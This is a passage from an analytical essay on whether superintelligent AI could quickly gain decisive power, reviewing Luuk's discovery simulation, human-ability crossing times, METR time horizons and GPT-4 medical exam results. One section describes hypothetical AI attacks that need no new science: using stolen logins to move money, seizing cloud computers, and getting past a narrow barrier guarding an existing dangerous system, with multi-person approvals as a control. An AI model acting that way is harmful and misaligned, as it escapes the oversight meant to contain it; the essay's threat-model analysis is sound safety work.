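Even a much better thinker may have to wait for evidence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that Archimedes, however brilliant, could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and observations that later generations built up. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A superintelligence would also begin with the knowledge of its time, and in the physical sciences it could add to that knowledge only as fast as experiments allowed. Luuk expects major breakthroughs to take months to years, and contrasts this with stories in which AI gains decisive technology within days or weeks.

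Luuk illustrates the argument with a simulation in which an agent searches for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. Some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of picking one at random. Luuk gives a "regular" agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent agent a β of 0.9, but a test takes equally long for both. His intelligence multiplier is the average time the regular agent needs to make all the available gains, divided by the time the superintelligent agent needs.

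If a fraction r of the available hypotheses is productive, an agent picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)r. The superintelligent agent's advantage at each step is therefore:

(0.9 + 0.1r) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9r)

The advantage approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 when productive hypotheses are extremely rare. It falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7, when half are productive, and disappears when all are, because a random choice then always succeeds.

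| Simulated setting | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

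The multiplier falls to 1.8 in the first setting because the remaining tasks are easy. The regular agent often succeeds at them by chance, so better judgement saves little effort. The superintelligent agent needs almost the same time in the first two settings, so nearly all the difference between 1.8 and 7.5 comes from the regular agent's mistakes. A physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one. The multiplier is still large in physical research, but the superintelligent agent needs over ninety times as long as it does in digital research.

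Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect superintelligence to take over quickly by inventing new physical technology. If the inventions are easy, ordinary intelligence would find them almost as fast. If they are hard, superintelligence has a large advantage but must still wait for many slow tests.

Luuk's numbers follow largely from his assumptions. The ceiling of 9 is the ratio of two values of β that he chose, and when he lowers the weaker agent's β to 0.009, the multiplier rises to about 55 in both digital and physical research. Nobody knows which values would describe real people and a real superintelligence. Luuk also keeps the length of a test fixed, although he concedes that better instruments could make later experiments much faster. Each test in the simulation gives a yes-or-no answer about one hypothesis, whereas a good scientist can design an experiment that provides evidence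 about several at once.

In the simulation, every agent also chooses from the same pool of hypotheses, which makes it a poor guide to the most worrying kind of superintelligence. The superintelligent agent reaches about the same level as the others, only sooner, and never has an idea that the regular agent couldn't have had. The simulation therefore supports the claim that experiments slow down even the best thinkers, but it leaves out the possibility that AI would find things people never would.

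### Dangerous actions that need no new science

The delay matters only if an attacker has to discover something about the physical world. Luuk accepts that many digital attacks do not require this. An AI system can test ways into a computer network at great speed, and could use stolen login details to transfer money or take over cloud computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made no scientific discovery. A dangerous system might also exist already, protected only by a narrow barrier, so the AI would need to get past the barrier rather than invent a weapon.

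Luuk proposes making the barrier slow and independent of any one person, for instance by requiring several people to approve an action or to use physical keys. In his digital setting, such delays made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower, but the superintelligent agent still finished in about a third of the regular agent's time. He also admits that companies have commercial reasons to give AI broad permissions and remove approval steps, so these barriers may be weakest where AI is most useful.

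Cotra and Narayanan disagree over a similar point. Narayanan expects AI to change the world gradually because organisations need time to adopt it and learn from its errors. Cotra replies that this describes how long the most cautious adopters will take, whereas she worries about where the first great harm will occur. Criminals and hostile AI systems would not wait for regulators or reluctant customers. In 2025, Narayanan said he saw no sign that AI was shifting the balance in computer security towards attackers. He was much more worried about pandemics, but he preferred to guard against them by controlling access to the necessary materials, which even a very clever attacker would have to obtain.

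### Where better thinking matters most

Luuk distinguishes harm that needs only control, harm that needs control and existing know-how, and harm that also needs the intelligence to discover something new. An AI system with authority over weapons or a bank's payments could do enormous damage without unusual ability, just as rulers of ordinary talent have done after inheriting a powerful state. Fraud, attacks on known software weaknesses and persuasion of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues measured depend mainly on access, speed and numbers. Human-level AI could do all of these, and restricting its access would help whether or not more capable systems followed.

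Better thinking matters more when the target is well defended or the method doesn't yet exist. An AI more capable than the best people could be better at finding an unknown weakness in a carefully protected network, designing a new pathogen or outmanoeuvring a capable government over several years, although nobody has measured how much better. The need for experiments would still limit how quickly it could develop new physical weapons. A state with such an AI would keep its advantage only if other states did not soon obtain similar AI.

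The strongest support for premise 2 is the danger that AI will produce work people cannot check. This danger depends only on how far the AI's understanding exceeds that of its reviewers, so the need for laboratory tests would not slow it down. It would also weaken the main defence against the other dangers, which is to restrict an AI system's access according to how far people trust it. People would have to base that trust on work they could no longer judge.

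## How wide the range of human ability is, and how long AI has taken to cross it

How soon AI would produce work that people cannot check depends on how far human-level AI is from being superhuman. The oldest argument that the distance is short is a drawing in Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It shows intelligence as a long line, with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein are side by side, and the line continues far to the right of them. People tend to picture a shorter line, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

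He puts the two humans together because their brains have the same parts and may differ only in minor genetic details. He says a chimp couldn't tell them apart. He leaves so much room to their right because he thinks the human brain is badly suited to research. It evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and it needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers.

Readers have taken two separate claims from this picture. One is that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's, and the other is that AI will pass from the village idiot to Einstein quickly because they are so close together. Yudkowsky's essay argues for the first claim and gives no dates, and he could be right about it even if the claim about speed is wrong. Only the claim about speed threatens premise 3, the assumption that a usable stretch of time separates human-level from superhuman AI. The blogger Scott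 Alexander spells out that claim in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, saying that, for all anyone knows, AI could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

The line also has no units. In the comments on the essay at the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon suggested measuring minds by how much design effort they take to build or by how much they can accomplish. By design effort, chimps are clearly much further from humans than humans are from each other, because the genetic differences took much longer to evolve. This is less obvious by accomplishment, because Einstein solved problems that the village idiot could not even understand.

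Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to measure what produces the accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, their achievements would differ greatly but their intelligence would not. This is a fair reason not to measure intelligence by accomplishment, but it doesn't justify measuring it by anatomy. Another reader pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, so judging by shared parts would place them next to Einstein too.

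### Grace's reply: broken copies of one design

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that this makes it easy to get from an artificial village idiot to an artificial Einstein. She argues that the cleverest people may have copies of the same design that work better.

She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to mend because almost all the car's design work is already done. Going from the first car that could do two miles an hour to a rocket car took about two centuries. Someone building their own car would therefore be wrong to conclude from the yard that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon match the fastest.

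Something similar may explain why people differ in intelligence. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, which natural selection gradually removes. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from such mutations, its extent depends on the balance between these two processes. People would then vary about as much whether improving the brain was easy or nearly impossible, so the variation is weak evidence of how hard improvement is. Grace allows that it would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

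She also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed dead humans long ago, and nobody took this to mean it would soon surpass living ones. A reader objected that electrical activity, which dead brains lack, is surely what matters. Grace agreed that this difference is important, and said clever and less clever brains must also differ in important ways that their overall structure doesn't reveal.

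The same reader raised a better objection, asking whether computers might also improve quickly as copies of one design. Grace answered that the best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that it would be strange for developers to have an excellent design but only broken copies of it. This answer was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Language models of very different ability often have similar architectures, and developers can improve them considerably by training them with more data and computation, which requires paying for hardware but not creating a new design each time.

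Grace's reply removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* likewise concludes that we can infer hardly anything about the pace of AI from the variation among people alone. The alternative is to look at how long AI took to cross the human range on tasks where it has already passed people.

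### Measured crossing times

AI Impacts has tried to work out when AI crossed the range of human ability on several tasks. The table below adds limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that Vael Gates and Richard Korzekwa supervised.

| Task | Where the crossing starts | Where it ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
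| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em | Better than average, 1997 | Superhuman, 2015 | 18 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20, or about 10 from a 2007 system |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 |

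The figure for draughts comes from a one-line summary by AI Impacts (2020). Chess has much fuller records, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to have named his source. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the human record was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match nine years earlier, but one match doesn't establish which player is stronger overall.

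The dates for the other games are rougher. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses about the early programs. She infers the end date from the program AlphaGo's victory over the world's top-ranked player in May 2017 and from a new version that, by October, was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100. For StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, Korzekwa (2020) bases the start date on private conversations with people who write game-playing programs. The end date is that of a program's victory over a player who apparently finished 13th in that year's professional circuit. This is a high professional level, although AI Impacts' table labels it "superhuman". The victory would look less impressive if the program could not issue commands faster than a person.

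The medical entry covers only the top of the human range. Specialists use photographs to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it. But her dates are 20 years apart, and the ten-year figure is right only if the count starts from a system published in 2007. The 1996 system already found 88 percent of cases, against an average of 82 percent for the specialists. It gave more false alarms, though, correctly clearing 84 percent of people without the disease, while the specialists cleared 95 percent.

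The end date also depends on the best system, which can be much better than the products clinics use. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans. Each found between 51 and 86 percent of the cases, and most did no better than human graders.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a person or program has to sort into categories, with five guesses for each picture. AI's crossing of the human range on this task looks quick partly because the two ends of the range are close together. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the "untrained person" is the median of five people who tried the task, with 19 percent wrong, and the "trained person" is a single annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures and got 5.1 percent wrong. Nobody has devoted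 a career to labelling ImageNet, so the best possible human score is unknown. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1 percent as average, requires half that error for superhuman performance, and finds that AI took four years to go from beginner to superhuman. It also reports that around 6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which makes small differences near the top hard to interpret.

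Despite these problems, the results from games are hard to reconcile with AI crossing the range of human ability overnight. Even if every starting date were five years too early, AI would still have taken more than a decade to cross that range in each game.

### Why crossings might take so long

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and he wrote his post after seeing that Grace's data was evidence against it. He considers several ways to reconcile the two.

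He thinks Grace's own explanation, harmful mutations, is incomplete. Mutations may explain why people differ, but he would still expect the gap between a mouse and an average person to be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

Perhaps chess is an unnatural use of the brain. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it runs very slowly even though the computer is fast. Most people may play chess in a similar way, while masters have learned to use more of the brain's power. Weak human players would then be close to the worst possible, and the range of ability above them would be enormous. This explanation should not apply to driving, which uses the brain's natural skills of seeing objects and moving among them. Yet when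 Alexander was writing, self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander next suggests that AI spends little time at a truly human level. A self-driving car shows the uneven capability profile again. It has superhuman reflexes but copes badly with ice or a stray animal, and its overall performance happens to fall within the human range. Alexander finds it suspicious that the average should land there so often. One of his readers answered that people only bother to compare themselves with machines when the contest is close, so they don't do it for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

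The last possibility is that the human range is vast. Alexander invents a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of this scale covers differences among humans, even though the village idiot is far above the chimp. A project that reached chimp level in five years could, at a steady pace, need another fifty to pass Einstein. Alexander thinks this possibility fits the data best, though he finds it shocking.

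It would not be entirely good news for people hoping for a slow step from human-level to superhuman AI, because evolution produced humans from apes quickly by its own standards. If it gained that much ability so fast, Alexander reasons, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the right kind exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. He adds that this doesn't resemble the AI progress he had seen, in which every improvement to a chess program or a self-driving car took a lot of work.

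How wide the range of human ability appears depends on what one measures. *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. It also mentions a mathematics competition in which a third of entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. But when the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people in abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, he often found a ratio of only two or three to one.

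### How the scale decides which gap looks large

Chess shows the difficulty clearly because it has an agreed measure of strength. Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected share of the points depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If the stronger player is *d* points ahead, the ratio of their expected scores is:

10^(*d*/400)

Every 400 points therefore multiplies the ratio by ten. AI Impacts gives a rating of about 800 for a beginner, 2882 for the highest human rating on record (Magnus Carlsen's, in 2014) and 3558 for the best program in July 2020. One can use these ratings to calculate the size of each gap in three ways.

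| Gap | Rating points | Ratio of expected scores | Stronger side's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner to best human | 2,082 | About 160,000 to 1 | 99.999 |
| Best human to best program | 676 | About 49 to 1 | 98 |

The human range is three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and the program when measured in rating points. It is over 3,000 times as wide when measured by the ratio of the stronger side's score to the weaker side's. The two gaps are almost the same when measured in points won, because the weaker side loses nearly every game in both cases.

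Rating points are the most sensible choice for a picture like Yudkowsky's, because distances along a line should add up. If Ann is 400 points above Bob and Bob is 400 above Carl, Ann is 800 above Carl. Ratios multiply instead, so if each of those gaps is a factor of ten, together they make a factor of a hundred. On the rating scale, a chess version of the picture would show the beginner and the champion far apart, with a shorter but substantial stretch beyond the champion.

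*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion post, goes further, claiming that the best human is closer to optimal chess than to the median player. If the average player is rated 1500, the figure AI Impacts quotes, Carlsen is 1,382 points above average and 676 below the best program of 2020. But that program did not play perfectly, and AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to chess performance. The 676-point gap is also approximate, because people and programs earn their ratings mostly in separate sets of games.

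Programs gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020. These averages give no sign that progress sped up or slowed down as programs passed the human record.

This steady pace is somewhat reassuring, but the 49 years overstate the time that matters for premise 3. The step in dispute starts from AI that can do a competent person's work, and a beginner at chess is not competent. AI Impacts quotes a rating of 2200 as professional level, which is 682 points below the human record. At 43 points a year, closing that gap would take about 16 years. In Go, the step from professional to superhuman play took less than two years, although crossing the whole human range took more than 30. Alexander notes that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and by Grace's dating AI was the world's best player in 2017.

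### Whether crossings are getting faster

The crossing times in the table seem to show AI speeding up, from half a century for chess to three years for ImageNet. Part of this apparent speed-up comes from how researchers collect such figures. If AI entered the human range on a task in 2012, that task could appear in a 2020 list of completed crossings only if AI finished within eight years. Slower crossings that began in the same year would be missing from the list. Text summarisation may be an example of a slow crossing, since *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that AI needed 14 years, from 2005 to 2019, just to get from beginner to average.

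AI finished crossing the human range in Go, StarCraft, diagnosing diabetic eye disease and classifying ImageNet images between 2015 and 2018, although it had entered those ranges at very different times. All four systems used deep learning, in which networks with many layers learn from large amounts of data. One new method seems to have completed several crossings at about the same time, including some that had been going on for decades. If so, the average speed of past crossings is a poor guide to the speed of the next, which would depend heavily on whether another such method arrived while AI was in the human range.

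Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that the clearest cases of AI crossing the human range in years rather than decades were on easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic and simple perceptual tasks. She expected general AI to cross it slowly, because if many separate skills each move gradually through the range at different times, their combined performance is unlikely to jump.

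A commenter on that post objected to using games as evidence at all. A chess champion is clever and highly trained, while a beginner may be just as clever but untrained. The long time AI took to cross the human range in chess might therefore reflect the value of practice, and the range of general intelligence might still be narrow. Testing this would require comparing people of different intelligence with the same amount of practice, ideally none. Nobody has produced crossing times on that basis, so the objection remains unanswered.

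Grace herself offers a reason why general AI might move faster than chess programs did. Those programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled. She estimates what doubling a human brain would do as follows:

1. Brain size varies among people with a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so a doubling amounts to roughly seven standard deviations.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so the doubling would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations.
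3. If intelligence accounts for half the variation in chess strength, and a standard deviation of chess strength is about 300 points, the gain would be about 300 points.

At that rate, it would take seven doublings to cover the 2,082 points from beginner to champion, compared with 35 to 69 for the old chess programs. If hardware doubled twice a year, roughly as fast as training compute has been growing, that would take three and a half years instead of 17 to 35. Grace considers each of the correlations problematic, the calculation extends a pattern among ordinary brains to a brain twice the normal size, and it is unclear whether AI would scale like a brain. Still, the calculation shows how crossing the same human range could take a few years or a few decades, depending on how much ability each increase in hardware adds.

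### Yudkowsky's concession and the record of language models

In 2025 someone wrote on X that the chart with the tiny gap had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year journey, which would be about five years. He also thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

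Some readers were puzzled, because they had always taken the picture to be about the space above Einstein, which recent AI has done nothing to shrink. Yudkowsky explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He withdrew that claim, at least in its original form, but still stood by his claim about the space above Einstein.

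How large a retreat this is depends on what he had predicted. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected AI at some point to leap far ahead of everything else in weeks or hours, and several years is slow by comparison. People who joined the discussion later often consider a few years extremely fast and think he has little to apologise for. But the leap was supposed to come from AI more advanced than any that existed in 2025, so his prediction has not yet been properly tested.

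Language models allow a rough test of this picture. Suppose GPT-2, from 2019, was about as clever as a chimp and GPT-4, from 2023, was already above the village idiot. That step took four years. If the step from village idiot to Einstein is tiny by comparison, an artificial Einstein should have followed within about a year, and it didn't. But if we start from Yudkowsky's later date, the release of o1, the distance may have been short, at least on hard mathematics, because OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about two years later, in September 2026.

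Both calculations assume that one can say when AI passed the village idiot, which is doubtful because AI's abilities are so uneven. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that language models make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge, so their progress is weak evidence of how fast a machine with humanlike reasoning would improve. Others attribute the slow progress through the human range to the training data. The internet has a nearly unlimited supply of ordinary people's writing, which lets a model learn to imitate an ordinary person fairly quickly. Examples of genius are scarce, so progress beyond that point would have to come from slower and more expensive methods. On this view, the slow progress is peculiar to language models, and a different kind of AI might cross the human range much faster.

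If that explanation were right, progress should have slowed once models could imitate ordinary people well. One relevant measure is METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at three and a half minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, though METR later made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

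According to the January figures, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Progress on these tasks therefore sped up during the years when, by Yudkowsky's dating, AI was surpassing the village idiot. This is good evidence against a general slowdown within the human range, although software is an area where developers can easily create training tasks and check the answers automatically.

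METR's measure cannot show how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability, because its scale does not run from beginner to champion. A skilled person can do both a three-minute task and a two-day task, so a system whose horizon grows from minutes to days has become able to work for longer without going wrong, but has not moved from one level of human skill to another. Even a system with a horizon of several weeks could do the work no better than the people whose times were used to measure the tasks.

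## What the medical exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show

Professional exams avoid one weakness of METR's time horizon, because people of known ability take them too. We can compare a language model's score with that of a junior doctor or a specialist. In 2023 and 2024, researchers gave medical exams to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and to its successor, GPT-4. GPT-4 did so much better that people began citing the improvement as evidence that AI would not stay at human level for long. Both models are now well out of date, but people still make this argument.

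### The US licensing exam

Doctors in the United States must pass a three-step exam, the USMLE, before they can practise without supervision. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of official practice material: a self-assessment with 2,173 questions and a sample exam with 376. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft and the fifth at OpenAI, so the study was not independent of GPT-4's developer.

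The models received two kinds of simple prompt. One contained only the question and the answer choices, and the other also included five solved questions, picked at random, before them. With both, the model had to choose an answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The exam's pass mark changes from year to year but is about 60 percent.

| Practice material | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) |
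|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | None | 49.1 | 83.8 |
| Self-assessment | Five | 53.6 | 86.7 |
| Sample exam | None | 56.9 | 84.3 |
| Sample exam | Five | 58.8 | 86.7 |

GPT-3.5 averaged just under the pass mark on the sample exam and well below it on the self-assessment. Its best result was 65 percent, on the third step of the sample exam when it was given examples. GPT-4 scored above 80 percent on every step in every condition.

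On public collections of medical questions, GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was often smaller, though it was still about 30 points on MedQA. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 81 percent and GPT-3.5 54 percent on MedQA's four-option US questions, and 75 and 45 percent on its questions from mainland China. The gain was between about 13 and 24 points on MedMCQA, another collection, and on six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, a general test. The smallest gain was on PubMedQA, which draws on research papers, when the prompt had no examples. GPT-4 scored 75 percent and GPT-3.5 72 percent, while Flan-PaLM, an older Google model, had reached 79 percent.

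The exam questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. Nori and colleagues checked for this by prompting the model to reproduce test questions and measuring how closely its output matched the originals. On SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading questions, the output came within 1 percent of the original wording 17 percent of the time. On the licensing questions, it never reached a 50 percent match. The check can miss memorised material, but the official questions were also behind a paywall, which makes them less likely to have been in the training data. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023), a study of a plastic surgery exam, applied the same check to 500 questions and found no matches. Memorised questions therefore probably explain little of the improvement.

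Nori and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96 percent, 93 percent of them were correct. At similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was correct only 55 percent of the time. This improvement could matter as much as the higher score to a doctor deciding when to double-check the model.

### The Israeli board exams

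Nori and colleagues compared the models with a pass mark, which is a poor guide to how doctors would have scored. *GPT versus Resident Physicians*, by Uriel Katz, Eran Cohen and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, April 2024), compared the models with doctors. It used the official scores of all 849 residents (doctors training as specialists) who took Israel's 2022 board exams in five core specialties. Each exam has more than 100 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 65 percent. Katz and Cohen (2023) released the exams as the *NEJM Medical Board Residency Exams Question Answering Benchmark*. Each model took every exam 120 times because a model's answers vary between attempts.

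GPT-3.5 failed in all five specialties. The table gives GPT-4's median percentile, meaning the share of residents it outscored.

| Specialty | GPT-4's percentile among residents | 95% confidence interval | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | 74.7 | 66.2 to 81.0 | Yes |
| Internal medicine | 56.6 | 44.0 to 65.7 | Yes |
| General surgery | 44.4 | 38.9 to 55.5 | Yes |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 23.4 | 14.8 to 44.5 | No |
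| Paediatrics | 17.4 | 9.6 to 30.9 | Yes |

In *A New Milestone for ChatGPT*, Stewart-Williams quotes a passage from the paper that says GPT-4 reached the passing level in all five specialties. According to the paper's abstract, it passed in four, and Stewart-Williams himself notes that it narrowly missed the passing mark in obstetrics and gynaecology.

Whether GPT-4 passed an exam was also a poor guide to how it compared with doctors. It passed in paediatrics although more than four in five residents did better, and it failed in obstetrics and gynaecology although it beat nearly a quarter of the residents. Cohen told Ynetnews, in *Israeli study shows ChatGPT scores better than doctors in license exams*, that GPT-4 never beat the highest-scoring resident.

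The comparison somewhat favoured the models. According to *LLMs’ Comparable Performance to Physicians on Medical Board Examination*, a summary of the study, the researchers translated the questions from Hebrew into English and left out those that required interpreting an image. Language can make a large difference to scores. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, a review of such tests, reports that ChatGPT scored 38.7 percent on Hebrew-language exams in obstetrics and gynaecology and 60.7 percent on English-language medical tests, though the questions differed.

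### The argument for a short step

One can argue from these results that the human-level stage could be short. In a single generation, AI went from failing or barely passing medical exams to scoring about as well as practising doctors. If the next generation improves by as much, it will outperform them, and the human-level stage will have lasted only as long as it took to develop one new model. That would leave little of the interval that premise 3 requires. Nori and colleagues made a weaker prediction, that larger models would keep bringing advances on "complex, real-world problems".

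The results from Canada fit this argument better than those from Israel. *Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance on the University of Toronto* compares both models with 321 family medicine residents on a 108-question progress test. GPT-3.5 scored 57.4 percent, almost the same as the average resident (56.9 percent). GPT-4, the next generation, scored 82.4 percent, about 10 points above the best resident (72.2 percent).

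### Most of the gain was below or within the human range

The Toronto result is unusual, because in most of the other comparisons GPT-3.5 scored below the doctors and GPT-4 scored within their range. On the Israeli surgery exam, for example, GPT-3.5 scored below every resident and GPT-4 scored slightly below the median. *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology* describes an 87-question mock exam on which GPT-3.5 scored 48 percent and GPT-4 scored 69. Two junior doctors with no specialist training averaged 43 percent, three trainee eye doctors 69 and five experts 76. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts was small enough to be due to chance, but these scores are not evidence that GPT-4 was better than the experts.

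In orthopaedics, GPT-4 sometimes still scored far below residents. *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons*, a review, includes a comparison by Massey and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored 29 percent, GPT-4 47 percent and residents 74 percent. The review also includes Turkish board exams on which GPT-4 outscored the real candidates, averaging 70 points to their 58.

Catching up with doctors may be easier than surpassing them, because a language model learns mostly from what people have written. A model that absorbs more textbooks will do better on exams, although textbooks don't contain medical knowledge that nobody has yet. But no doctor remembers everything in the textbooks, so a model could beat every individual doctor by remembering more of what the profession knows. This may be what happened in Toronto, where the test rewarded breadth because it had only nine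 or ten questions on each of many areas of medicine. The people GPT-4 beat there were also still in training, and the best of them may not have been as good as the best family doctors.

### The step took longer than the release dates suggest

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to *GPT 4*, an online history of the model. The releases were only 104 days apart, and someone who assumed the improvement between them took that long would have expected superhuman medical AI by the summer of 2023.

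| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Early 2022 | August 2022 | About half a year |
| Public release | 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 104 days |

The training dates, which come from OpenAI, make the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 look shorter than it was. In *GPT-4*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI says it had spent the previous two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer for the purpose with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new system. Both models therefore came from the same project, and the time between them is much shorter than the time it took to develop GPT-4.

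Comparing GPT-4 only with GPT-3.5 also leaves out progress elsewhere. Before GPT-4's release, Med-PaLM, Google's medical adaptation of Flan-PaLM, had scored 67.2 percent on the four-option US questions in MedQA, about halfway between GPT-3.5's 53.6 and GPT-4's 81.4. Part of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 had therefore already been achieved by another system. GPT-4 was still a considerable advance, because it answered directly, whereas Med-PaLM needed special prompting and combined several attempts at each question.

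It is also unclear how much more computation the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 required. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size or training compute. If GPT-4 needed many times as much compute as GPT-3.5, another step of the same size might have to wait for new data centres and the money to build them.

These dates suggest that AI took about two years, not a few months, to go from weak student to competent doctor. Even if a similar step from competent to superhuman also took two years, governments and hospitals could have little time to prepare.

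### An exam has a maximum score

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by roughly 35 percentage points, from about 50 percent to about 85. It could not do so again, because the result would be 120 percent. A fairer way to define an equal step is by the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

At 50 percent the odds are 1, and at 85 percent they are 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. Multiplying by 5.7 again gives odds of about 32, or 97 percent.

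| Correct answers | Odds of being right | Wrong answers per 100 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50 | |
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 15 | 35 |
| 97% | 32 to 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 99.5% | 182 to 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The exact scores that Nori and colleagues report give much the same result. The next equal step would end between about 96 and 97 percent, depending on the practice material and the prompt.

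A model could keep improving at the same rate while its exam scores appeared to level off, so small later gains would not prove that progress had slowed. A score of 97 percent could also be superhuman on a particular exam, since Ynetnews reports that the Israeli residents scored from 30 to 85. But the exam would then leave little room for higher scores, so it could not show how far the model had surpassed doctors.

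Mistakes in the answer key would also make the last few percent of the score unreliable, as wrong labels do in ImageNet, and a model that knew more than the examiners would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. If 3 questions in 100 had a wrong or disputable answer, a perfect doctor might score 97. Odds are an imperfect measure of progress too, since the remaining questions may be difficult in a different way from those the model already answers correctly. Going from 85 to 97 percent could take much more or much less work than going from 50 to 85.

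### Answering exam questions is a small part of a doctor's work

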